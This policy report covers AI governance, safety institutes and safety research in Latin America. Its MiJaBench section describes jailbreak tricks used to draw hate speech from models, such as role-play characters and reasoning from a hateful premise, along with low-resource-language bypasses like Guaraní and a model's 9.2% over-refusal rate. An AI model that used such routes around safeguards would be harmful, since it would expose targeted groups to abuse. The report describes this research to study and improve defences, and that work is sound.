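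On 13 November 2025 the White House announced frameworks for trade agreements with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala, all with digital clauses. Argentina promised to recognise the United States as a safe destination for personal data and not to discriminate against American digital services. The other three promised not to tax such services. These clauses could limit how a country treats American technology companies, but they were not enough to make governments refuse AI texts. Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala had all voted for the nuclear resolution two weeks earlier, and none left the Madrid agreements a year later.

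OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion. The prospect of this investment gives Milei a reason to keep regulation light, though the letter does not commit anyone to build the data centre.

In October 2026 Argentina joined the Kyoto Vision, a White House initiative in which 17 countries promised to give researchers better access to AI tools, scientific data and infrastructure, according to Inversor Latam's *Soberanía tecnológica en la era de la IA* (2026). The United States and Chile endorsed both the Kyoto Vision and the New Delhi Declaration, so countries did not have to choose between them, and loyalty to Washington cannot explain why Argentina stayed out of the declaration.

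UN voting records show a similar mixture. The UN's account of the December 2025 disarmament votes lists the United States among the opponents of seven resolutions, on subjects from military AI to outer space. Argentina voted against three of them, abstained on three, and did neither on the seventh. Paraguay opposed none. Argentina clearly leans towards Washington but does not always vote with it.

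American pressure elsewhere in the region has been more direct. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments, and Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly in protest at court orders against American social media companies. Neither measure was about frontier models. Brazil continued to argue for UN leadership on AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons, but deputies considering legal obligations for American developers have seen that a dispute over technology can lead to tariffs.

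There is therefore strong evidence that both governments align their foreign policy with Washington, but only circumstantial evidence that this alignment explains any particular refusal.

### The case for refusing, and a critic's reply

The best argument for the two governments is that the region already has too many overlapping AI processes. Milei's complaint about duplication was about multilateral programmes in general, but it applies well to AI. A small ministry might have to follow the UNESCO and CAF summits, eLAC, the Ibero-American Alliance, the UN dialogue and the international AI summits, and much of what they produce is documents and meetings. BRICS leaders, who disagree with Milei on most other issues, also warned against duplicated efforts.

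On this view, a government does better to cut costs for investors and choose a few partners who bring money. Milei pointed out in Madrid that companies had applied to invest more than $210 billion under Argentina's incentive scheme for large projects. But these are only applications, and many are for mining and energy rather than AI. The duplication argument is also weaker for the Alliance than for most of the other processes, because its members plan to share language models and computers that already exist.

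Dissociation can also be defended as a way to let willing countries proceed. García Moritán (2026), in *Consenso en organismos internacionales*, an Argentine opinion article, argues that a strict rule of consensus tends to produce paralysis or empty texts. He prefers "flexible consensus", in which countries that disagree stand aside and the others continue. He compares this with Southeast Asia's regional bloc, ASEAN, where some members can carry out an economic agreement first and the rest join later.

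Madrid produced a declaration where Cuenca had failed, which supports him. If the region's governments accept standing aside more widely, those that want rules on frontier models could adopt them without waiting for Argentina and Paraguay. But this argument only defends how the two governments refused, without giving them a reason to refuse.

Fabián Ruocco, who directs the Argentine organisation INARIA, is the government's most direct critic on this subject. He warns that Argentina could end up outside the global rules on AI, and he sees its absence from New Delhi and its support for the Kyoto Vision as a single change of course. In *La encrucijada digital de la Argentina*, Ruocco (2026) accepts that AI should speed up science but wants the country to keep its "ethical antibodies", and he calls for neither a brake on AI nor blind acceleration.

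His criticism depends partly on a generous reading of the New Delhi text, which Inversor Latam describes as preventive in spirit. The declaration contained no safety duties, so Argentina avoided none by staying out. The nuclear resolution would have suited his argument better, because Argentina voted against a specific demand for human control that it could have supported without giving anything up.

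## Safety institutes, safety research and the regional language model

Argentina's government has rejected more diplomatic texts on AI than any other in Latin America, yet Buenos Aires has the region's largest community of AI safety researchers. Most of them are students or volunteers. Elsewhere in the region, universities and small non-profits also do safety research with little help from the state. No Latin American government appears to have an AI safety institute, and none belongs to the international network of such institutes. Brazil has come closest, with a detailed proposal from two think tanks and a small budget for a related centre.

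### What an institute does

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Most of the later institutes have no regulatory powers. They test models, publish their methods, and work with companies and each other.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AISI (now the AI Security Institute), describes the network's first guide to good practice. The guide covers the steps an institute would take to test, for example, whether a new model could help a beginner break into a hospital's computers. Its engineers first decide exactly what to measure and choose tasks that fit, such as attacks on a series of practice networks. They then give the model tools, time and better instructions to get the best performance they can, because a careless test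 would make it look safer than it is. They also read the logs, since a bug in the test can look like a failure by the model, and record the settings so that another team can compare its results.

Safety institutes' budgets vary widely. Britain planned to spend more than $65 million a year on its institute, South Korea between $7 million and $14 million, and Singapore about $7.5 million, according to figures from late 2024 that CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank, reproduced in its proposal. Singapore's budget is probably the most useful comparison for a Latin American government, because its institute is part of a university centre and focuses on testing and local languages.

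### What membership of the network gives a country

The network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI listed the same ten members in July 2026, and there is no sign that a Latin American state has joined since.

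Countries outside the network can read what it publishes, and some of it would suit a poor ministry. France's institute has written advice for evaluators who are short of money and staff. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform, then running a cheap test to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute has written about testing a complete AI system rather than the model alone, which a health ministry needs to do before it puts a chatbot in its clinics.

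Members of the network gain a say in how the methods develop. The American institute has been open about using this influence. Its draft guidance contributed to the discussions in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the institute, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

Members also test models together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, they compared safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, an official language of Kenya. The exercise did not include Spanish or Portuguese, although hundreds of millions of people speak them. A Latin American member would have had reason to propose both.

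Membership in the network probably doesn't bring access to unreleased models, because developers arrange that access with individual institutes. It also doesn't oblige a government to impose any regulation. The network now presents its work as a way to build trust and encourage adoption, so a minister could justify joining on development grounds alone.

### Brazil's plans for an institute

Brazil reportedly announced at the Paris summit in February 2025 that it would create an institute focused on environmental applications of AI. There is no public evidence that it has done so. CEBRI's proposal, published seven months later, notes that Brazil had no institute and does not mention the announcement.

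The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) did most of the work on the proposal, with support from CEBRI and partial funding from Microsoft. ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes the proposed institute as an independently governed technical and advisory body drawn from several sectors of society. Its staff would do research, write guidelines, and connect Brazilian organisations with foreign institutes. They would adapt existing testing methods where possible.

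The word "opportunities" changes the mandate considerably, because ITS Rio and CEBRI want the institute to give equal attention to making AI safe and to helping Brazilians benefit from it. They think the first institutes concentrated too much on risk, and report growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerates the danger. They also worry that loose use of "safety" and "security" could turn AI governance into a national security matter and crowd out questions more relevant to development. They cite evaluating frontier models as an example of what other institutes do, so their institute could do it too, but they don't require it.

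Not everyone consulted wanted such a broad mandate. The think tanks discussed the design with more than 40 foreign researchers in Paris and then with more than 25 Brazilians, about two-thirds of them from government organisations. One suggestion was that the institute should cover only safety and risk, organised around "red lines" that AI must not cross, such as mass surveillance and social scoring. These would be limits on how AI is used, not on what a model can do.

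An institute that only advises cannot make a foreign company hand over a model, but it could supply the expertise the data protection agency would need under Brazil's AI bill.

The designers give no cost estimate. They suggest using public money, private money or both, perhaps through an existing body such as Inmetro, the national metrology institute. Matching Singapore's spending would cost Brazil nearly 40 million reais a year, about as much as the government has planned in total for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI under an AI plan that runs until 2028. The centre is meant to make AI systems already in use in Brazil easier to explain, audit and supervise. It could grow into a safety institute, though it is unclear whether it has opened.

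By comparison, Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* reports a package of 2.2 billion reais for AI infrastructure, including a supercomputer intended to rank among the world's ten most powerful. This is 55 times the centre's planned budget, so Brazil is evidently committing more money to computing power than to checking the systems that run on it.

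Inmetro already has a small public body whose mission includes safety. Inmetro's *Artificial Intelligence Center* describes an effort to let Brazilians "safely use products and services that integrate AI", with priorities set largely by industry. Inmetro has useful experience in testing products and accrediting laboratories, but its engineers would still have to learn how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and would need access to one.

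There have been calls for something similar elsewhere in the region. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) recommends national or regional institutes to oversee high-risk systems, and training in AI auditing for regulators. These institutes would be closer to supervisors of particular uses than to the British or Japanese institutes. A regional institute makes financial sense for small states, but its members would have to agree on a host, a budget and a list of tests, and the region's ministers have already had difficulty holding a summit every year.

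### The International AI Safety Report

Latin American experts have played a modest part in the International AI Safety Report, the main international survey of research on AI risk. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the report, and Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, led the work. The first full edition, published in January 2025, involved 100 experts, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel.

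Brazil nominated André de Carvalho, who heads the mathematics and computing institute at the University of São Paulo's São Carlos campus, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). Chile nominated Raquel Pezoa Rivera, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo. These are the same three countries that signed summit texts on severe risk. Panel members commented on drafts, while Bengio and the writers decided what to include.

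Nominating an expert takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of a government's priorities. But it does mean that all three governments could consult someone who had read the evidence on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before most ministers had heard of it.

### Safety researchers and the people who pay them

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, co-founded by Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo, has a couple of hundred members and close ties to the University of Buenos Aires. It runs introductory courses and workshops where members rebuild recent safety experiments in code. It also offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend, which is about the closest thing the region has to a regular route from undergraduate to published safety researcher.

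Its members work on the same problems as researchers at frontier companies. They have studied whether people can detect bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, and whether a debate between two models can help a human judge spot errors. They have also worked on making tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks more reliable. Much of this work comes from weekend competitions and conference workshops, and a good result may go no further if nobody is paid to continue it. No university in the region seems to have a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety.

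The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales studies large-scale disasters, including those AI might cause, and publishes in Spanish. It is based in Spain but works on Latin America. Smaller groups in Brazil try to connect safety research with the national debate on regulation.

Two of the best-known training programmes have closed. Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, introduced students to work on catastrophic risks, and the AI Futures Fellowship brought early-career researchers to ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Both trained people for a field with very few jobs in Latin America, which gave many of the most promising participants good reason to leave the region.

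Foreign donors have paid for most of this work, with much of the money coming from those connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given the region's safety groups about $800,000 in a few grants. Dependence on so few donors is risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund collapsed too, and groups in the region had to cancel planned activities. This dependence also makes local institutions wary, since a Latin American university may not want to appear to serve an outside agenda.

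National science councils fund plenty of AI research but seem to have no programmes specifically for safety. Safety work can still get public money through projects on other topics. Brazil's science ministry, for example, helped pay for the region's best-known safety benchmark through a project on building "digital humans".

### MiJaBench and unequal refusals

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents MiJaBench, a benchmark of 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese designed to make a model produce hate speech. The researchers built it at the Federal University of Goiás to test whether models protect different groups of people equally. Most safety tests put all attacks on minorities into one category, so a good average score can hide a group that the model hardly protects.

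The researchers built each prompt from a hateful statement about one of 16 groups, one of 21 kinds of scenario, such as history or science fiction, and one of four tricks for getting round safeguards. One trick gives the model a fictional character to play, and another asks it to reason from the hateful claim as a premise. A large Chinese model, Qwen-3-235B, then rewrote the three parts as a single request. The researchers produced about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. The Portuguese prompts started from statements originally in Portuguese, since insults often don't translate well.

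They ran the whole set on 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. Three other models classified each answer as harmful or harmless, and the majority label matched that of human experts for 90.5% of a sample. The main measure is the defence rate, the share of attacks that a model resists.

Within a single model, the defence rate varied by as much as 42% depending only on the target group. Bigger models were not always fairer. In the Qwen family, the overall rate rose from 2% in a very small model to 16% in one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). The larger model resisted 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters resisted 36% of all attacks, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which resisted 28%.

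The pattern was similar in Portuguese, though the gaps were smaller. The table covers the groups that appear in both languages and shows how far their defence rates were from the average in each language.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
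| Indigenous peoples (US or Brazil) | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| People with disabilities | −8.05 | −4.07 |

A model that protects every group equally badly has no gap, so a smaller gap doesn't mean better protection. Brito and colleagues think the models learned from American debates in English which groups to protect, and apply those distinctions less sharply in Portuguese. The comparison is rough because the source material differs between the two languages, as do some of the groups covered.

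As a remedy, the researchers also trained the small Llama model on pairs of answers, one harmful and one a proper refusal, but left out every prompt about Native Americans. Its defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%, apparently because it had learned something general about hate speech instead of a list of protected groups. When the researchers left the reasoning trick out of the training, the defence rate against it also rose, though less, from 6% to 39%.

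There are good reasons not to read too much into the exact numbers. The commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were cheap and are now well out of date. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The prompts cover only hate speech, so they don't test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

MiJaBench uses the methods of safety research to study a development and inclusion topic. Brito and colleagues attacked the models, measured how often the safeguards failed and then tried to repair them. Researchers who can do this for hate speech in Portuguese could learn to do it for cyberattacks, if they had the right experts and kept the results secure enough.

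### Safeguards in other languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a language with less training data. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several such languages, including Guaraní. GPT-4 gave harmful help with about 16% of the Guaraní requests, compared with about 1% in English. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and there seems to be no large public test of current models' safeguards in any of the region's indigenous languages.

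This matters well beyond Paraguay because anyone with a translation tool can send a request in Guaraní and translate the answer back. A gap in one language therefore weakens the model's protection everywhere. This gives developers a selfish reason to want these tests, and Latin American researchers have access to the speakers needed to run them properly.

Portuguese is better served. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety training for a small Brazilian model, which then did better on safety than four comparable models and about as well on general ability. The model wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests, about the same rate as three of the four. Such refusals are a real problem for users, and MiJaBench does not measure them.

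Spanish has far more speakers in the region than Portuguese but nothing as large as MiJaBench. Existing Spanish tests cover stereotypes, and several measure general ability. Extending MiJaBench to Spanish would be an obvious next step, and would cost little compared with any of the infrastructure that governments are paying for.

### Latam-GPT

The region's best-known AI project is Latam-GPT, an open language model that others can download and adapt. Chile's AI centre, CENIA, coordinates the project with universities, libraries and other organisations across Latin America, and launched the model in Santiago in February 2026 with President Gabriel Boric present.

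CENIA reportedly built the model by taking a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters and continuing its training on text from the region. The reported budget of about $550,000 came mainly from the development bank CAF and CENIA itself, and was far less than frontier developers spend on a single model. Amazon's cloud service supported the work, and the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile is to provide computing power for later versions.

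Latam-GPT is meant to improve Latin America's representation in AI and strengthen its sovereignty. Foreign models are trained mostly on English text and can be vague or wrong about Latin American history, law and slang. Latam-GPT's builders want a model that is more accurate about the region and that its governments and companies can run without asking a foreign supplier. The Ibero-American AI Alliance now plans to build on Latam-GPT, among other projects.

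CENIA does not seem to have published a systematic safety evaluation of the model's refusals, resistance to attack or dangerous capabilities. The lack of a test for dangerous capabilities is the least worrying of these gaps. If the model is an adapted Llama, anyone who wants that level of capability could already download the original, and training on more text about Latin America is unlikely to make it much better at designing pathogens.

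Ordinary safeguards are a bigger concern. Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so Latam-GPT may not behave as the original Llama did in tests. A ministry that used it in schools or clinics would want to know whether it insults disabled people when provoked, and whether it is easier to manipulate in Spanish than in English.

CENIA can hardly object to such tests, since it endorsed the civil-society paper that called for regional audit laboratories. It could begin with MiJaBench's 17,980 public Portuguese prompts, which would take little computing power to run. To test the model in Spanish, which most of its users are likely to speak, someone would first have to write the prompts.

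## Why development and inclusion come first

Latin American governments have funded supercomputers, language models and training courses but spent very little on safety tests, and their joint declarations reflect the same priorities. Six factors could plausibly explain this: the region's lack of frontier developers, the organisations that support its summits, the legal models available to it, its history of economic dependence, its shortage of specialists, and the belief that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each leads to a prediction that the record could contradict.

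### No frontier developers at home

A government whose country builds no frontier models has no developer to inspect and few engineers to consult. It can also leave safety testing to other countries, which economists call free-riding. If British testers persuade a company to fix a dangerous model, Chileans benefit as much as the British do, and Chile pays nothing. Levy Daniel said at Brookings' February 2025 panel *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* that foreign companies generally design the AI systems Latin Americans use, and that the region has had little debate about what to ask of those companies.

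The lack of frontier developers does not fully explain the silence on frontier risk. Kenya has none either, yet it belongs to the international network of safety institutes. Mexico wrote the UN's first resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, though it has no such weapons itself. In climate negotiations, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and several neighbours formed a group in 2012 that has pressed for deeper cuts in emissions, although their own emissions are small.

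A narrower version of the explanation is better supported. Digital ministries want investment and cheap access from AI companies, and may hope to have developers of their own one day. Mexican senator Alejandra Lagunes, who led a national AI alliance that Congress created, wanted a strategy "that will take us from consumers to developers", according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow* (2024). She warned that "regulating based on fear" could halt innovation and stop Mexico from catching up. Chile's science minister spoke similarly about fear in Geneva two years later. Politicians who think this way want to build up local developers before adding to developers' duties.

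### Who prepares the texts

Small ministries rely on outside organisations for studies, first drafts and staff, and each organisation offers help in the areas it knows. For UNESCO, CAF and ECLAC, those areas are ethics and development. At Montevideo, the assistance UNESCO and CAF could offer influenced which projects ministers chose.

The same influence appears, less obviously, in the region's AI index and in a proposed regional council. ECLAC's division of productive and business development coordinated the index with Chile's CENIA, according to ECLAC's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). Economists who study productivity will naturally want to measure adoption, talent and investment. One of the ministerial summits produced the proposal for an intergovernmental AI council, which IAPP's *AI regulation in Latin America* describes as aligned with UNESCO's recommendation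 on ethics. A council on that basis would give the existing approach a permanent institution.

An ethics mandate can still cover severe risk. UNESCO's recommendation, which 193 states adopted in 2021, includes safety and security among its principles. It also holds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. UNESCO's staff could have cited either passage to justify a regional project on testing models. A lack of expertise to run such a project probably held them back more than a lack of authority to propose it.

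If the organisations' mandates matter, the same governments should accept different language when someone else prepares the text. They did so at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, where the hosts included severe risk in the draft and Brazil, Chile and Mexico each accepted it at one or both meetings. The language also differed when Mexico's disarmament diplomats brought their own resolution to the General Assembly.

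But the prediction failed in Geneva in July 2026. The UN Secretary-General had invited governments to discuss frontier systems, and Latin American ministers, speaking for their own governments, still talked about access and capacity. Brazil also chose to emphasise inequality and disinformation when it chaired the G20, so the priorities cannot come only from UNESCO, CAF and ECLAC.

### Rights law and the European model

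Legislators in a hurry reuse existing law, and Latin America has a lot of human-rights law. The American Convention on Human Rights dates from 1969, and a regional court in San José, Costa Rica, applies it. Some countries went further after their dictatorships ended. Argentina, for example, gave the main human-rights treaties constitutional rank in 1994. Lawyers can therefore draw on treaties, precedents and experienced judges when they think an algorithm discriminates, but they have almost nothing comparable for loss of control over an AI system.

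The EU's AI Act is just as convenient because the EU publishes its laws in Spanish and Portuguese, so a drafter in Bogotá or Brasília can copy a definition without translating it. Many countries had also followed Europe before. In *Artificial intelligence*, an International Bar Association article (Deslandes, 2026), Chilean lawyer Patricia Silberman said the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules resemble the EU's more than those of the United States. Her colleague Jose Luis Ambrosy described the regional agenda as a "risk-based framework inspired by Europe" that focuses on fundamental rights.

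Rights law and the European model sometimes conflict. Levy Daniel notes that the rights organisation Access Now objects that a risk-based law tolerates some risk to people's rights if a company meets certain conditions. Both approaches still focus on the people a system affects, and therefore on how it is used.

Brazil, Chile and Colombia have not faithfully copied the EU's chapter on powerful models. Brazil's senators adopted part of it but defined systemic risk by its effect on rights. Chile's and Colombia's governments left it out, and timing is a poor explanation. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. Other EU institutions wanted to add them after seeing how capable the new systems were. The Brazilian jurists who wrote the basis of the Senate bill finished in December 2022, too early to copy those duties, and senators added them later.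 But Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the final text, and Colombia's followed in 2025, so both governments could have read the chapter in Spanish beforehand.

The European model therefore explains the form of the region's bills better than it explains what they leave out, which may owe more to cost. Andrea Saffie, another Chilean lawyer, told Deslandes that European requirements for testing, documentation and incident reporting can strain regulators with few resources and push innovation into the informal sector. Chile's Transparency Council, an independent public body, had warned in 2024 against "excessive or premature regulation".

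Even the EU law's general appeal has limits. Speakers at a 2025 conference doubted that Latin America would adopt similar rules, according to *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Legislatures were discussing hundreds of AI bills at the time, but very few have become law. Deslandes names Peru's 2023 law and El Salvador's 2025 law.

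### Foreign control as the main danger

Dependency theory, a Latin American account of how poorer economies remain subordinate to richer ones, has its roots in ECLAC. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who led the commission in the 1950s, argued that countries exporting raw materials fall behind because their exports become cheaper relative to the manufactured goods they import. If a shipload of copper buys ten machines in one decade and eight in the next, Chile must export a quarter more copper to buy ten again.

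Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto developed the political side in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969). They argued that foreign interests often work through local groups that profit from the arrangement. A country can therefore build factories and grow quickly but remain dependent.

The comparison with AI is easy to make because Latin America supplies minerals, electricity and data, then pays for models that foreign companies train, update and price. If foreign ownership is the problem, a model that passes every safety test can still do harm by working so well that a country can no longer manage without it.

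This kind of language is common well beyond the political left. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, warned in Americas Quarterly's *Regulating AI on Latin America’s Terms* that the region could become "a regulatory colony of Silicon Valley and Brussels". He is not a typical dependency theorist, since he wants clear rules partly to attract investment. Washington plans to export complete AI systems, and officials compared the plan to a "digital Monroe Doctrine", according to LatinAmerican Post. The original 1823 doctrine warned European powers to stay out of the Americas, and the United States later used it to justify its own interventions.

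The best evidence for this explanation is the 2025 BRICS statement, in which leaders discussed artificial general intelligence and worried mainly about who would own it. But if fear of foreign control leads governments to neglect safety, those with less of that fear should pay more attention to safety. Argentina's and Paraguay's governments both welcome American technology and investment, yet neither has made frontier risk a priority. The theory is also an uncertain guide to policy, since a government could use it to argue for strict rules on foreign developers.

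Governments that talk about sovereignty do not want to keep foreign companies out, either. In September 2026 the Latin American and Caribbean Economic System (SELA), an intergovernmental body, and a European institute published a report on a regional strategy for digital sovereignty. The report's title mentions both sovereignty and cooperation with large technology companies, according to Prensa Mercosur's *SELA y EIIS publican informe sobre diplomacia tecnológica y soberanía digital* (2026). Concern about dependence probably explains why sovereignty became so prominent in 2026, but not why ministers had already left out frontier models in 2024.

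### Too few specialists

A subject usually gets into a negotiated text because a negotiator proposes it, explains it and defends it when others want to cut it. Few Latin American officials could do this for frontier risk. Levy Yeyati notes that many governments lack the technical teams to audit AI systems or enforce rules on them. Levy Daniel reports that ChatGPT wrote one Costa Rican bill in its entirety. The bill calls for developers to reduce bias and audit their algorithms but contains no practical steps for doing so.

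The shortage of specialists also affects the vocabulary. Levy Daniel told the Brookings panel that "AI safety" has no settled meaning in the region and no perfect Spanish translation. Specialists could agree on a term and explain it to ministers. Without them, each ministry takes the phrase to mean the problems it already handles, such as privacy or bias.

The shortage tends to persist because trained people leave for lack of jobs, and few advocates remain to persuade governments to create them.

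Severe risk is therefore likely to appear in a text when specialists have access to the people who write it. Mexico's disarmament diplomats fit this pattern well, since they wrote with some precision about technical failures in nuclear command. Brazil also fits, since years of hearings and expert work preceded its bill with duties on general-purpose models.

Argentina is the hardest case to explain by a shortage of specialists, because it has the region's largest community of safety researchers but one of its least receptive governments. Specialists evidently need a government that will listen. Chile also fits the explanation poorly. It sent ministers to Seoul and nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report, but then proposed a bill without duties on frontier developers. The shortage may be a result of governments' priorities as well as a cause, since a government that does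 not care about frontier risk has no reason to hire people who understand it.

### Is talk of catastrophe a distraction?

Many scholars and rights groups think that warnings about catastrophe distract from the harm AI already does. This view is based partly on "Ethics for the majority world", a 2022 article by Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. She argues that the dominant AI systems already cause violence on a large scale. In her account, companies extract people's data, algorithms sort and govern people, and automation lets those responsible avoid blame.

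Joana Varon of Brazil and Paz Peña of Chile have studied how such systems affect poor women. One of their cases comes from Salta, a province in northern Argentina whose government worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. In 2018 the governor claimed it could do this five or six years in advance. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the test data contained near-copies of the training records, which made the system look more accurate than it was.

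These authors wrote before the first AI safety summit, and catastrophic risk was not their main subject. ITS Rio and CEBRI come closer to the full argument in their proposal for a Brazilian institute, where they worry that a focus on national security could crowd out questions more relevant to development.

The argument that catastrophic risk is a distraction is strong from the point of view of a ministry with two people working on AI. If they work on engineered pandemics, they have less time for a faulty welfare algorithm that is cutting off families this month. The families can show the letters ending their benefits, while much of the evidence on pandemic risk comes from tests that AI developers run themselves.

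Those developers may also gain from the warnings. If the greatest danger is a future system that only a few companies understand, governments will need those companies' advice and may examine their present conduct less closely. Strict rules could keep out smaller rivals and open models, which poorer countries rely on. And the people harmed by the welfare algorithm had no say in a definition of "safety" that leaves out what happened to them.

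Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who represented Oceania and was the Brookings panel's bluntest speaker, said that "the very idea of safety has been colonized" and that the safety movement ignores present harm. Craig Ramlal, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad, preferred to widen the term to include the poor representation of creoles and Indigenous languages, dependence on foreign systems, and the threat to jobs in tourism and call centres. A wider definition would bring more people into the discussion, but a government could then claim to have a safety policy without considering how frontier models are tested.

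One of several good replies to the distraction claim comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, who published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern. However, the experiments measured only public opinion, and only in two rich countries. A ministry has limited staff, so work on catastrophic risks could still take people away from work on immediate harms.

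A second reply is that severe harm and present harm overlap. In 2022 criminals without today's AI models disabled computer systems at Costa Rica's finance ministry and later at its public health service, and the president declared a national emergency. Jam Kraprayoon, who spoke about Southeast Asia at the Brookings panel, expected AI to make such criminals more effective, and noted that tools for defence may cost more than poorer countries can afford. On this reasoning, countries with weak defences have more reason to care about dangerous capabilities than the countries where AI developers are based.

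Loss of control could also happen gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government, because institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. This argument resembles what Latin American economists have long said about dependence. A government could treat both dependence and loss of control as real problems.

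The ministry still has only two employees. The distraction argument is a good reason to deal with the welfare algorithm first and to insist that safety tests cover local languages. It is a weaker reason to do nothing about frontier models, since some useful steps take little work, such as asking developers for the safety documents they already prepare for the EU.

The distraction argument has little direct support as an account of how governments behave. Lagunes and Chile's science minister objected to fear because it might slow innovation, which is a different complaint. The civil-society groups that prepared a common position for the Geneva dialogue should be the most receptive to the distraction argument, yet they included frontier systems in their demands. The argument may still affect which experts ministries invite, but it is hard to find a minister who gives it as a reason for leaving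 out severe risk.

### What voters think

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that governments are simply following their voters when they put development and inclusion first. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) asked national samples in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asked how much they trusted various governments and the EU to regulate AI effectively.

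| Answer | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 39% | 48% | 35% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 41% | 37% | 47% |
| More excited than concerned | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| Trust the United States to | 35% | 35% | 24% |
| Trust the EU to | 31% | 26% | 35% |
| Trust China to | 39% | 32% | 38% |

Only the United States, Italy and Australia had a larger share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI than Brazil did. The answers on trust also fit poorly with two of the explanations. Brazilian legislators have borrowed heavily from the EU, but only 26% of Brazilians trust it to regulate AI well, fewer than trust the United States. Argentines and Brazilians trust the United States about as much as their own governments, so fear of American control does not seem to be shared across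 the region. It may be stronger in Mexico, where half of respondents trust their own country and a quarter trust the United States.

People also want more regulation. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) surveyed 2,003 internet users in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in February and March 2025. Of the whole sample, 80% agreed with the statement "My government needs to do more to regulate AI", including 36% who agreed strongly. This was close to the average across all 16 economies in the survey. The figure probably overstates the demand, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and an online sample misses those without internet access. It also doesn't show what kind of rules people want.

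The same respondents were fairly positive about AI, and 59% said they trust it. The researchers also asked about more powerful systems but published those answers only for all 16 economies combined. Trust fell from 51% for AI that performs narrow tasks to 40% for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. *Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), the researchers' article about the results, connects this fall to visions of machines beyond human control.

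*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found a similar mixture among Argentines, with 46% willing to trust AI and 79% accepting or approving of it. People can approve of AI without knowing much about it. In the wider study, about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI or how people use it (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 2025).

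The public shares specialists' concern about losing control of AI. It was among the most common fears in a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil and Mexico, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many people described AI that "takes control". Yet Brazil was also one of the four countries where people were most inclined to think that AI would improve society. Brazilians can evidently expect AI to help the country and still feel uneasy about it in daily life.

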